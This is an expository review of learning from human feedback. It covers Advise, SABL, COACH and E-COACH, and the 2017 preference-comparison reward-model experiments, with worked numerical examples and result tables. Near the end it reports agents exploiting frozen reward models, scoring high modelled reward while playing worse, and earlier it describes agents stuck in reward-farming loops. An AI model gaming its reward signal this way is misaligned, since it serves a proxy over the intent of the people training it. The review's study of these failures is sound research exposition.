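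With reward shaping, agents could get stuck in endless loops when feedback was rare or unreliable, a problem Knox and Stone had already found with human reward alone. In Frogger, where winning brings 500 points, this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to use 1.

They also enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 grid with four cars, which has 33,360 states. With their old settings, the other three methods no longer made any difference, because the influence of feedback faded long before the agent had learned the larger game. Advise still helped, and its one setting, C, did not need to change because it describes the teacher rather than the game.

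A designer won't know C for a real person, so has to assume a value. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than it did without feedback. When it assumed 1, it learned faster than with the correct value. Griffith and colleagues warn against relying on this gain from overestimating C, because when feedback is rare, the agent may trust a mistaken label that nobody corrects.

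The oracle was easier to learn from than a person. It always labeled the action just taken, so the agent didn't have to work out which action a label referred to. Griffith and colleagues left that problem, credit assignment, for later work. The oracle's mistakes were also random, so they tended to cancel out as labels accumulated, whereas a person who misunderstands a situation may give the same wrong label every time.

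People can also change their labels on purpose. A referee for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Policy Shaping*, asked how Advise would handle shaping, in which animal trainers stop rewarding earlier steps as they move on to later ones. Griffith and colleagues replied that feedback only guides exploration and that the task reward teaches the final behavior. That answer is reasonable for Advise, but it doesn't help an agent with no task reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* later based a different algorithm on feedback that changes with the agent's policy.

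### Twenty-six human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the oracle with 26 volunteers. They watched recorded games of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, which largely removed the credit assignment problem. Because everyone judged the same moves, any difference in the results had to come from the labels.

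The researchers then gave each person's labels to a new agent, which played 1,000 games while learning from the task reward. They assumed a C of 0.7 and used the formula that allows several good actions in a state. Every volunteer first judged both boards without being told what silence meant. Half of them then judged mirrored versions of the same recordings after hearing that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. The other half heard that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games:

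| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected human teachers to do worse than the simulated one, but they did better. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won. People approved of several ways of winning. The result shows that a teacher who accepts only one right answer can hold the agent back when there are others. It doesn't show that people are more reliable than the oracle in Griffith and colleagues' experiments, because those games were designed to have a single best action in each state.

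On average, the volunteers were silent after 30% of moves. Telling them that silence meant approval lowered the scores on both boards, by 42 points on the second. This may be because they then pressed "correct" less often, and Advise learns only from presses. Telling them that silence meant criticism made little difference. Both instructions came after the open-ended round, so fatigue could have lowered the later scores, but it should have affected the two groups about equally.

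The researchers also reanalyzed the labels from the open-ended round, treating each silence as a label. Counting silence as "good" improved the agents' scores, and it was the better choice even for people who had been told that silence would count as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues explained this by the quality of the recorded play, rather than by people meaning approval when they said nothing. An agent that received "good" for every move in the recordings also did better than one that received "bad" for every move. The experimenters had played these games themselves, so most of the moves were sensible, and labeling any of them "good" steered the agent away from worse moves it hadn't seen. The same rule might have done harm with recordings of a poor player.

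### SABL: inferring what a trainer's silence means

A fixed meaning for silence will be wrong for some trainers. A dog trainer who gives treats and never scolds is silent when the dog gets something wrong, while one who only scolds is silent when the dog gets something right. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms that account for these habits. The first, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), differs from Advise in that it learns from the trainer alone.

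SABL assumes that a trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks it was correct stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives praise. One who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes. The probability of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a correct action, and
- εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after a wrong one.

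Suppose ε is 0.05 and the trainer mostly gives praise, with μ+ at 0.1 and μ− at 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. An agent choosing among four actions starts by giving each a probability of 0.25 of being correct. If it tries one and gets no response, that action's probability drops to 0.05. If the trainer mostly punishes, the values of μ+ and μ− are reversed, and the same silence raises the probability to 0.67. If the trainer is equally likely to be silent after correct and wrong actions, the probability stays at 0.25.

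In SABL, praise multiplies the odds that an action is right by (1 − ε) / ε, and punishment divides them by the same factor, however often the trainer withholds feedback. This is the same update as in Advise with C equal to 1 − ε. SABL also learns from silence, but it needs to know μ+ and μ− in advance.

The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I is for "inferring"), estimates them during training. Once presses have shown which action is correct in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after correct and wrong actions there. It then uses that estimate to interpret silence elsewhere, which improves its guess about the policy, and repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. For each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

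α × (praise − punishments) + β × silences.

The first part is Advise's D multiplied by a positive weight, α. The second part is the number of silences multiplied by a weight, β, which is positive if this trainer's silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests criticism.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field while a rat arrived every two seconds from one of 12 points around the edge. For each rat, the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in. Its choice didn't affect where the next rat appeared, so the task didn't require planning. The researchers recruited students and members of dog-training groups. They called a trainer "balanced" if that person responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. Of the 227 training sessions, 125 had trainers who mostly responded only to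 correct actions, 93 had balanced trainers, 6 had trainers who mostly responded only to wrong actions, and 3 had trainers who rarely responded at all.

The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that treat feedback as numbers and average it. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as 0, like Cobot. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the others in 17% and 19%. The handling of silence can't explain this gap, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence too. The result supports treating feedback as evidence about the right action, but SABL also counted only the last press after each action, which let a trainer correct a slip, while the other algorithms added up all the presses.

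The second study, with 26 people who finished at least one session, tested the value of inferring trainers' habits. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. SABL's rate had been 53% in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of experienced dog trainers in the second, who tended to give praise and withhold punishment. SABL had less to learn from when these trainers gave no feedback.

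The advantage will probably be smaller with other trainers. In three further studies on Mechanical Turk, about 86% of the sessions that Loftin and colleagues analyzed had a balanced trainer, and 11% had one who mostly gave praise. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow did not significantly change how people gave feedback.

In simulations where trainers had more extreme habits, a wrong assumption about those habits slowed learning or prevented it. In a grid world with 192 possible policies, I-SABL identified the right one after an average of 69 steps when the trainer mostly gave praise. With the same trainer, SABL took 153 steps if it assumed a balanced trainer, and usually failed if it assumed one who mostly punished. The simulated trainers followed SABL's model exactly, so these figures are a best case.

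The model also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. Most volunteers stuck to one pattern, but some said they had changed on purpose. One began by rewarding every correct response and switched to occasional rewards as the dog improved. At first, this trainer's silence meant that the dog was wrong, but later it could also follow a correct action. I-SABL cannot represent this change.

### Deep Policy Shaping

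Advise counts labels separately for every state, so a label on one square has no effect on any other. This is impractical for a robot arm, which may never be in exactly the same position twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, replaced the counts with a neural network that estimates the probability that each action is good in a given state. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, keeps Advise's C. If the network estimates that an action is good with probability y, the predicted probability of the label "right" is yC + (1 − y)(1 − C), and training adjusts y to fit the labels. As in Advise, the agent multiplies the result by the policy it has learned from the task reward.

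They tested it on a simulated arm with two joints, again with a program as the teacher. They averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings, because a designer can rarely tune settings with real people. When all the feedback was correct, Deep Policy Shaping earned 16% more reward during training than an agent without feedback, and 11% more than DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning version of one of Knox and Stone's combinations. With 75% or 60% of labels correct, its reward did not differ significantly from either agent's. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account of the same work, they also compared the methods, each at its best settings. In that comparison, Deep Policy Shaping beat DQN-TAMER by 14% with 75% correct labels, but had no advantage with 60%. They gave it the true value of C in every test, and left experiments with human trainers for later.

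## COACH: feedback that depends on how the agent currently behaves

TAMER, Advise and SABL interpret feedback differently, but they all assume that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people to judge the same step taken by dogs with different histories.

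### The same step after three histories

People recruited on Mechanical Turk each trained a virtual dog. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, describes the grid as two rows of five tiles. The dog started on the second tile of the bottom row and had to reach the last tile of that row without stepping on the two grass tiles in between. A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass. A "good" dog went around it in five steps, the shortest permitted route. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass, but it first stepped left, away from the goal, and took seven steps in total.

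The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog bad, alright or good, and showed examples of all three. After every step, the participant moved a slider between punishments, such as a mild electric shock, and rewards, such as treats. The researchers coded the answers from -50 to 50, with 0 for "Do Nothing". The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. It made two trips in its usual way, and on the third trip every dog took the alright route. All participants therefore saw the same first step on that trip, a move to the left, which was an improvement for a bad dog, nothing new for an alright dog and a decline for a good one.

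| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 | 20.7 |

The formerly bad dogs received significantly more positive feedback than either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). The alright and good groups did not differ significantly. The paper does not report the number of participants, but its means, standard deviations and test results suggest roughly 15 to 25 people per group.

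The evidence that people praised the formerly bad dogs is weaker than the evidence that they treated them better. The mean feedback was above zero in a one-sided test, with a p-value just under 0.05, but it was well below the median because some people punished the step. The researchers also told participants how good their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect.

Fatigue may be one reason praise faded in earlier studies, but it can't explain this result, because all the participants judged the step after two trips.

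This is a problem for any method that, like TAMER, stores one judgment per action. Advise has a similar problem because it counts every "right" label as lasting evidence. If a trainer praises the step left five times while the dog is still learning to avoid the grass, five later punishments only return the odds to where they started.

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, found a similar effect in a larger study. They recruited 900 people for six trials to watch recordings of a program playing Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout and rate its play from 1 to 5. Compared with people who had seen nothing beforehand, those who had first watched a beginner rated a mediocre player higher, and those who had first watched an expert rated it lower. Both differences were significant in all three games. When the researchers showed the score in Pong, watching the beginner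 first still raised ratings, but the effect of watching the expert was no longer quite significant.

These participants rated only two recordings each, so they probably weren't following a teaching strategy. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the result to a contrast effect, the tendency to judge something against what came before it. They treat this effect as a bias that damages training. To estimate the damage, they trained agents on game rewards that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In Breakout, the average score fell from 24.2 to as low as 0.3. But in Beam Rider, three of the six shrinking schemes produced better agents than the unaltered reward did.

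The agents in these simulations maximized the sum of their rewards, so a smaller reward for the same action misled them about what the action was worth. But MacGlashan and colleagues argued that feedback that changes with the agent's behavior is useful if the agent's algorithm interprets it correctly.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, Q minus V, which is how much better an action is than what the agent does on average. Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and its behavior in all other states stays the same. The advantage of each action then depends only on the agent's habits in this state:

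| What the agent usually does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Worst and best equally often | 5 | -5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best 90% of the time, worst 10% | 9 | -9 | -4 | +1 |
| Always the best action | 10 | -10 | -5 | 0 |

The January 2017 version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* uses a similar three-action example to show that the advantage reproduces three strategies that behavior analysts teach to trainers. One is fading praise: as the agent adopts the best action, the feedback for it falls from +10 to 0, so the trainer can gradually stop giving it. Another is giving feedback in proportion to improvement. When the agent always takes the worst action, switching to the best one gets twice as much feedback as switching to the middle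 one, which signals to the agent what matters most.

The remaining strategy is to reward improvement. The trainer gives the middle action +5 if the agent has been taking the worst action, but -5 once the agent has learned the best one. This guides the agent toward the right behavior even when it is far from it and unlikely to find it by chance. The paper calls this strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the approach of the same name behind Advise.

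The dog experiment only partly fits this account. The advantage has the right sign for the dogs that improved and for those that got worse. But an alright dog that took its usual step should have received about 0, and its mean feedback was -18.3, the lowest of the three. Wang suggests this may be because trainers become disappointed when an agent performs at the same level for a long time. Participants with an alright dog had already judged the same step on two trips, and the script prevented the dog from responding. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on the agent's past behavior, but not that people report the advantage. Wang accepts that real feedback is richer than the advantage function can represent.

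### The update rule

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which learns to estimate values. After each step, the critic estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected, and passes it to the actor. If people give roughly the same information, the program doesn't need a critic. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on this idea. An unrelated method based on corrective advice has the same name.

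COACH adjusts a set of numbers, θ, that determine the probability π(s, a) of taking each action in each state. After an action that receives feedback f,

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) measures how much the probability of the chosen action would change if each number in θ rose slightly. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Actions the agent takes more often would also get more updates, so the rule divides by π(s, a) to compensate.

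In the simplest version, θ holds one preference for each action in each state, and an action's probability is proportional to exp(preference). The rule then works out as follows:

- The preference for the chosen action changes by α × f × (1 − its probability).
- The preference for every other action changes by −α × f × (that action's probability).

Suppose the robot on the six-square floor stands on the bottom middle square, with all four preferences at 0 and each action at a probability of 0.25. It steps right, and the trainer presses "good". With α at 1, which is unusually high, the preference for right rises by 0.75 and the others fall by 0.25 each, so the probability of stepping right becomes 0.48. A second "good" for the same step raises it to 0.65. The second press adds less to the preference for right (0.525) because the robot was already more likely to step right.

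COACH has a guarantee, which comes from a standard result about such updates. The average feedback for each action has to satisfy

average f = Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in that state. The average update then points in the direction that increases the return, and the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. If v(s) is the state value V, the feedback is the advantage. If v(s) is 0, the feedback is the action value itself.

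Because v(s) can be any number, a trainer can add the same bonus to the feedback for every action in a state without misleading the agent. Suppose the trainer adds 1 to all feedback on the bottom middle square while the four actions are still equally likely. The extra point raises the preference for right by 0.75 when the robot steps right, which happens a quarter of the time, and lowers it by 0.25 the rest of the time. These changes cancel on average. A constant bonus makes individual updates more erratic, but it doesn't create a positive circuit, as it can for an agent that adds up its rewards.

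The condition is still hard for a trainer to meet. To give the exact advantage, a person would need to know each action's value and how likely the agent is to take it. In practice, trainers estimate the agent's policy by watching the agent. Nobody has shown that people's feedback meets the condition on average, and the feedback for the alright dogs suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

### Delay, traces and silence

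The basic rule assumes that the trainer responds to every action before the next one. Real-time COACH is a version for agents that act too fast for the trainer to do this. It adds up the presses that arrive during a step, as TAMER does, and credits them to the action the agent took a fixed number of steps earlier. On a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the researchers used a delay of six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which introduced a later version with neural networks called Deep COACH, used a delay of one step, or just over a second.

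A trainer who presses only occasionally may want to reward more than one action. For this, Real-time COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, a record of recent actions that fades over time. At each step,

e = λ × old e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), and

change in θ = α × f × e.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. With λ at 0, only the action at the chosen delay gets credit. With λ at 0.95 and 33-millisecond steps, an action one second before that one gets about 21% as much credit. With λ at 0.9999, an action one minute before it gets 83%. The program can keep several traces at once and link them to different buttons, so a trainer can use one button to judge the last moment and another to reward everything that led up to it.

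When the trainer is silent, f is 0, so θ doesn't change and the agent keeps its current policy. This is the right response if feedback is read as an advantage, because 0 then means that the action was about as good as usual. The trainer can stop when satisfied without announcing that training is over. But unlike I-SABL, COACH can't infer anything from silence, so if a trainer praises correct actions and never punishes wrong ones, COACH learns nothing from the wrong ones.

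Wang reports that in a pilot study, some enthusiastic trainers gave feedback so often that it could destabilize an agent learning with traces. Wang notes that this can happen if people give only the sign of the advantage, pressing +1 for anything better than usual and -1 for anything worse. Suppose that in some state the agent takes a slightly better action 90% of the time, with an advantage of +1, and a much worse one 10% of the time, with an advantage of -9. The advantages average 0, as they always do under the agent's current policy, so on average they give no credit to the actions that led there. But the signs average +0.8, so with a long trace, earlier actions get credit for leading to this state even if they were poor choices. Wang's remedy is to give the trainer separate channels, with a short trace for frequent comments and a long one for occasional verdicts.

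### Three algorithms and three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same edge without entering the six squares in between. The simulated trainers used three kinds of feedback. "Task" feedback was +5 at the goal, -1 on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise. "Action" feedback also gave +1 for each correct move. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and cut off any attempt at 1,000 steps.

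| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace, and reached reasonable behavior with λ at 0.9, though more slowly than Q-learning |
| Action | Did poorly because of positive circuits | Did slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Did poorly for most of the time; 14% of runs were still failing after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Did best |

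Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suits its assumptions. COACH was the only one that learned reasonable behavior from all three kinds of feedback, although it needed a trace for task feedback. Real trainers don't respond to every step, so Wang also varied how often the improvement feedback arrived. TAMER failed to converge when fewer than 60% of steps received feedback, while COACH did about equally well as long as at least 30% did.

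These results show what happens if trainers behave as COACH assumes, but they don't establish whether people behave that way. The comparison may also have put TAMER at a disadvantage. According to the paper's formula, its version of TAMER added each piece of feedback to the existing prediction. Knox and Stone's algorithm first subtracts the old prediction from the feedback, so that new feedback can replace old. Without this step, praise from early in training stays in the total until punishment cancels it, which matters most when the trainer's standards change.

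### Five behaviors on a TurtleBot

The researchers also tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it moved forward or backward, turned one way or the other, or did nothing. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, -1 and +4. The +1 and -1 buttons used a trace with λ at 0.95, and the +4 button used one with λ at 0.9999. The program used hand-designed features to record where the colors of a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder appeared in the camera image. The trainer couldn't see this information.

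In three of the five behaviors, the robot responded only to the ball:

- In "ball following", it went to the ball.
- In "push-pull", it approached the ball from a distance and backed away when close.
- In "hide", it backed away from the ball when close and turned away when far.

The other two behaviors required the trainer to combine things the robot had already learned. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot traveled back and forth between them, although the trainer had never taught it the complete sequence. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used a method from animal training called luring. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Because of the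 long trace, this one press rewarded the whole approach, from turning toward the cylinder to stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned each behavior in under two minutes, including the time spent checking the result. TAMER learned the three that involved only the ball. It failed at "alternate" because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it drifted off course when it had to return. It also failed at cylinder navigation because its trainer could not reward a long sequence of actions with one press. Even in the simpler tasks it tended to forget, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback.

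To find out why, the researchers set up a case in which rewarding a behavior made TAMER stop doing it. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which the program added up to one large reward. Next, the trainer taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When the robot then saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer pressed "good" once, and the robot moved forward.

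For example, suppose, with made-up numbers, that when both objects are in view, TAMER predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer presses "good" once, for a reward of 1. TAMER treats this 1 as the correct label for staying, so its error is 1 − 4 = −3. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 2.5, which is below 3, so the robot moves forward.

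COACH has no prediction to correct, so any positive reward makes staying more likely, and a smaller reward has a smaller effect. The researchers built this case to expose the problem, but a trainer could cause it by accident. Someone who praises a new behavior heavily and then gives less praise as the robot masters it is giving TAMER the same sequence of rewards. A little praise can do more harm than none, because TAMER ignores silence and keeps its prediction.

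The robot study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with noisy camera data and very fast decisions. The researchers report only whether the robot learned each behavior, with no success rates or repeated trials, so it's unclear how reliable the method is. The only trainer was one of the authors, who deliberately used fading praise and feedback in proportion to improvement, the strategies COACH is built for. The robot also used a variant of the update rule that changed the action preferences more directly, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly cover it. The study didn't include Advise or SABL, because at the time both had worked only with a separate entry for each state.

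### The missing discount factor

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what COACH does if trainers give other kinds of feedback. One of the four authors, Michael Littman, had also worked on COACH. They considered three types:

- **Reward feedback** is the immediate reward for the last action, as a programmer would define it.
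- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Advantage feedback** is the advantage under the agent's current policy.

COACH has no discount factor, so with reward feedback it values a distant reward as much as an immediate one. In an example from the paper, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going right brings 10 points immediately. Going left brings 4 points and then another 10. With discount factor γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which beats going right only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth 9, but COACH counts it as 14 and goes left even though going right is worth more.

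According to the paper's abstract, COACH can behave suboptimally with all three types of feedback. The detailed discussion supports this for reward and policy feedback, but concludes that COACH should converge under advantage feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued. This makes sense because a trainer who reports the advantage has already discounted later rewards.

Shah and colleagues repaired the algorithm for tasks that consist of separate attempts. Their version, episodic COACH or E-COACH, counts the steps since the attempt began and multiplies the update at step t by γ^t:

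e = old e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), and

change in θ = α × γ^t × f × e.

The trace starts at zero in each attempt and doesn't fade. In the example with γ at 0.5, the second reward on the left now counts half, so the agent compares 9 with 10 and goes right. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges under all three types of feedback. For reward feedback, they showed that its updates match, on average, those of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that leads to a local optimum or to a point where learning stalls. For advantage feedback, they used the fact that later advantages average zero, so the long trace doesn't change the average update.

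The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's policy receives 1 at every step forever, so it is less reassuring for tasks that end at a goal. If feedback stops at the goal and γ is 0.99, a four-step route earns a discounted total of only 3.94. An agent that forever repeats one correct step and then a step back receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a total of about 50. This loop is a positive circuit, and E-COACH can learn it because its trace makes it maximize the discounted sum of feedback. The trainer could prevent this loop by punishing wrong steps with -1 instead of giving 0.

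In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three types of feedback. The simulations used ten runs per combination and no human trainers. In the 2017 comparison, however, similar feedback trapped Q-learning in loops. A lower discount factor or a different treatment of the goal could explain the difference.

Shah and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works with several kinds of feedback because a designer can't know in advance which kind a trainer will choose. People give different feedback even when they are teaching the same task. In the 2025 paper *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. Nine people scored wrong answers only by how many of the correct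 cards the robot had picked, seven only by how many of the rules its cards satisfied, and 20 by both. The researchers then trained a separate model with each person's scoring formula, and some of these reasonable formulas produced significantly better models than others.

The formulas used only the robot's current answer, yet they accounted for 84% of the variation in a typical participant's scores. Nearly everyone scored correct answers close to 10, which probably improved the fit. The robot's attempts also followed a script and mostly got better, so it is hard to separate the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of its improvement on the last one. Still, the result suggests that an action's quality can explain much of the feedback people give, even if their standards also shift with the agent's behavior.

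## The 2017 human-preferences experiments and the move to comparisons

COACH learned each of its robot behaviors in under two minutes, so a trainer could watch the whole process. An agent that learns an Atari game from screen images may need thousands of hours of play. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train such agents with a few hours of human time. They had people compare short clips of the agent's behavior and trained a reward model on the answers. The agent then learned from the reward model, mostly while nobody was watching. This became the usual design for learning from human feedback, and researchers later used it to train chatbots.

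### Clips, answers and a reward model

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Another program trains the reward model on the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program ignores "can't tell".

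Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, in the Atari games. Shorter clips saved little time, because people still had to work out what they were looking at. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that range.

People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. This changes the predicted probability P to 0.9 × P + 0.05, which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. One wrong answer then adds a penalty of at most −log 0.05, or about 3, whereas the penalty has no upper limit without the adjustment.

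To find informative pairs of clips, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for the Atari games they also played the game for five minutes. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

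| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the programmed reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, and as good as training on the game's score in some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Moving forward on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
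| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused the agent |

The robot tasks and games already had programmed rewards. The researchers hid these from the agent and used them to measure how well it had learned. They also built a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward. In the robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. In most of the games, people's answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

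People did better in two cases, apparently because they gave more useful credit for partial progress. The instructions for a four-legged robot asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to move. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, whereas an agent that learns from the score first has to pass cars by chance. But in Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Q*bert and Breakout.

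The backflip shows why someone would want this method, since no programmed reward for it existed. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip than the comparisons did. The agent practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, so the judge saw at most about 1% of the practice. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so the backflip shows what is possible but doesn't measure reliability.

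### True scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robot tasks and the new behaviors. They reported no measurements of this. They also wrote that comparisons were as useful as scores for learning what people want, and they tested a similar claim by changing what the reward model learned from.

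In the changed version, the simulated judge gave the true total reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimizing the squared error. Learning from comparisons worked much better for the robot tasks. For the Atari games, the two versions often performed very differently, but neither was consistently better.

The researchers attribute the robot result to wide variation in the size of the rewards. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 100. A reward model that predicts 90 for the third has a squared error of 100. One that swaps the first two has a squared error of only 1 + 1 = 2, although it ranks the worse clip higher. Training therefore concentrates on the large totals. When the model learns from comparisons, ordering the first two clips correctly matters as much as ordering any other pair. In the Atari games, the researchers had limited every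 reward to the range from -1 to 1, which mostly avoids the problem.

A program, not a person, gave the scores in this experiment. The robot version used 700 simulated answers per task and five runs, and the Atari version used about 5,500 per game and usually three runs. The simulated scores were perfectly accurate and contained all the information in the comparisons, because two totals show which is higher. The robot result is therefore evidence against predicting unscaled totals with squared error, but it is weak evidence against having people score clips from 1 to 10, because nobody can give a 100 on that scale. The Atari result is the closer parallel because the rewards had a limited range, and it favors neither method. Neither result shows whether people are more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them, because a program is perfectly consistent either way.

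### Which advantages need comparisons

Christiano and colleagues listed three differences between their method and TAMER. TAMER learned from ratings, it had the person watch the agent as it behaved, and researchers had applied it only to tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude faster. Only the first difference concerns comparisons. Most of the new method's other practical advantages over live feedback come from using recordings or a reward model, and an engineer could use both with scores instead of comparisons.

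With recordings, nobody has to watch in real time or estimate the judge's reaction time, whether the judge compares clips or scores them. Cederborg and colleagues, for example, used recordings without comparisons, asking volunteers to label individual moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. Like a comparison, a score for a whole clip wouldn't show which of the 25 steps was good.

A reward model lets the program reuse old judgments. An answer such as "clip A is better than clip B" can still be correct after the agent has changed, but a trainer who scores improvement would later score the same action differently. TAMER also learns a model of the trainer's rewards, and Knox and Stone used models from earlier training sessions to guide new agents. Reuse has limits. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers would have enough influence.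 When they collected every answer at the beginning, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had been trained on too little of the later behavior to predict how people would judge it.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze fully trained reward models and used them to train new agents. In three of their nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept receiving answers. The new agents had found behavior that earned high reward from the model but lowered their game scores. When answers kept coming, judges could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common. People therefore still had to give feedback throughout training, even when they judged recordings.

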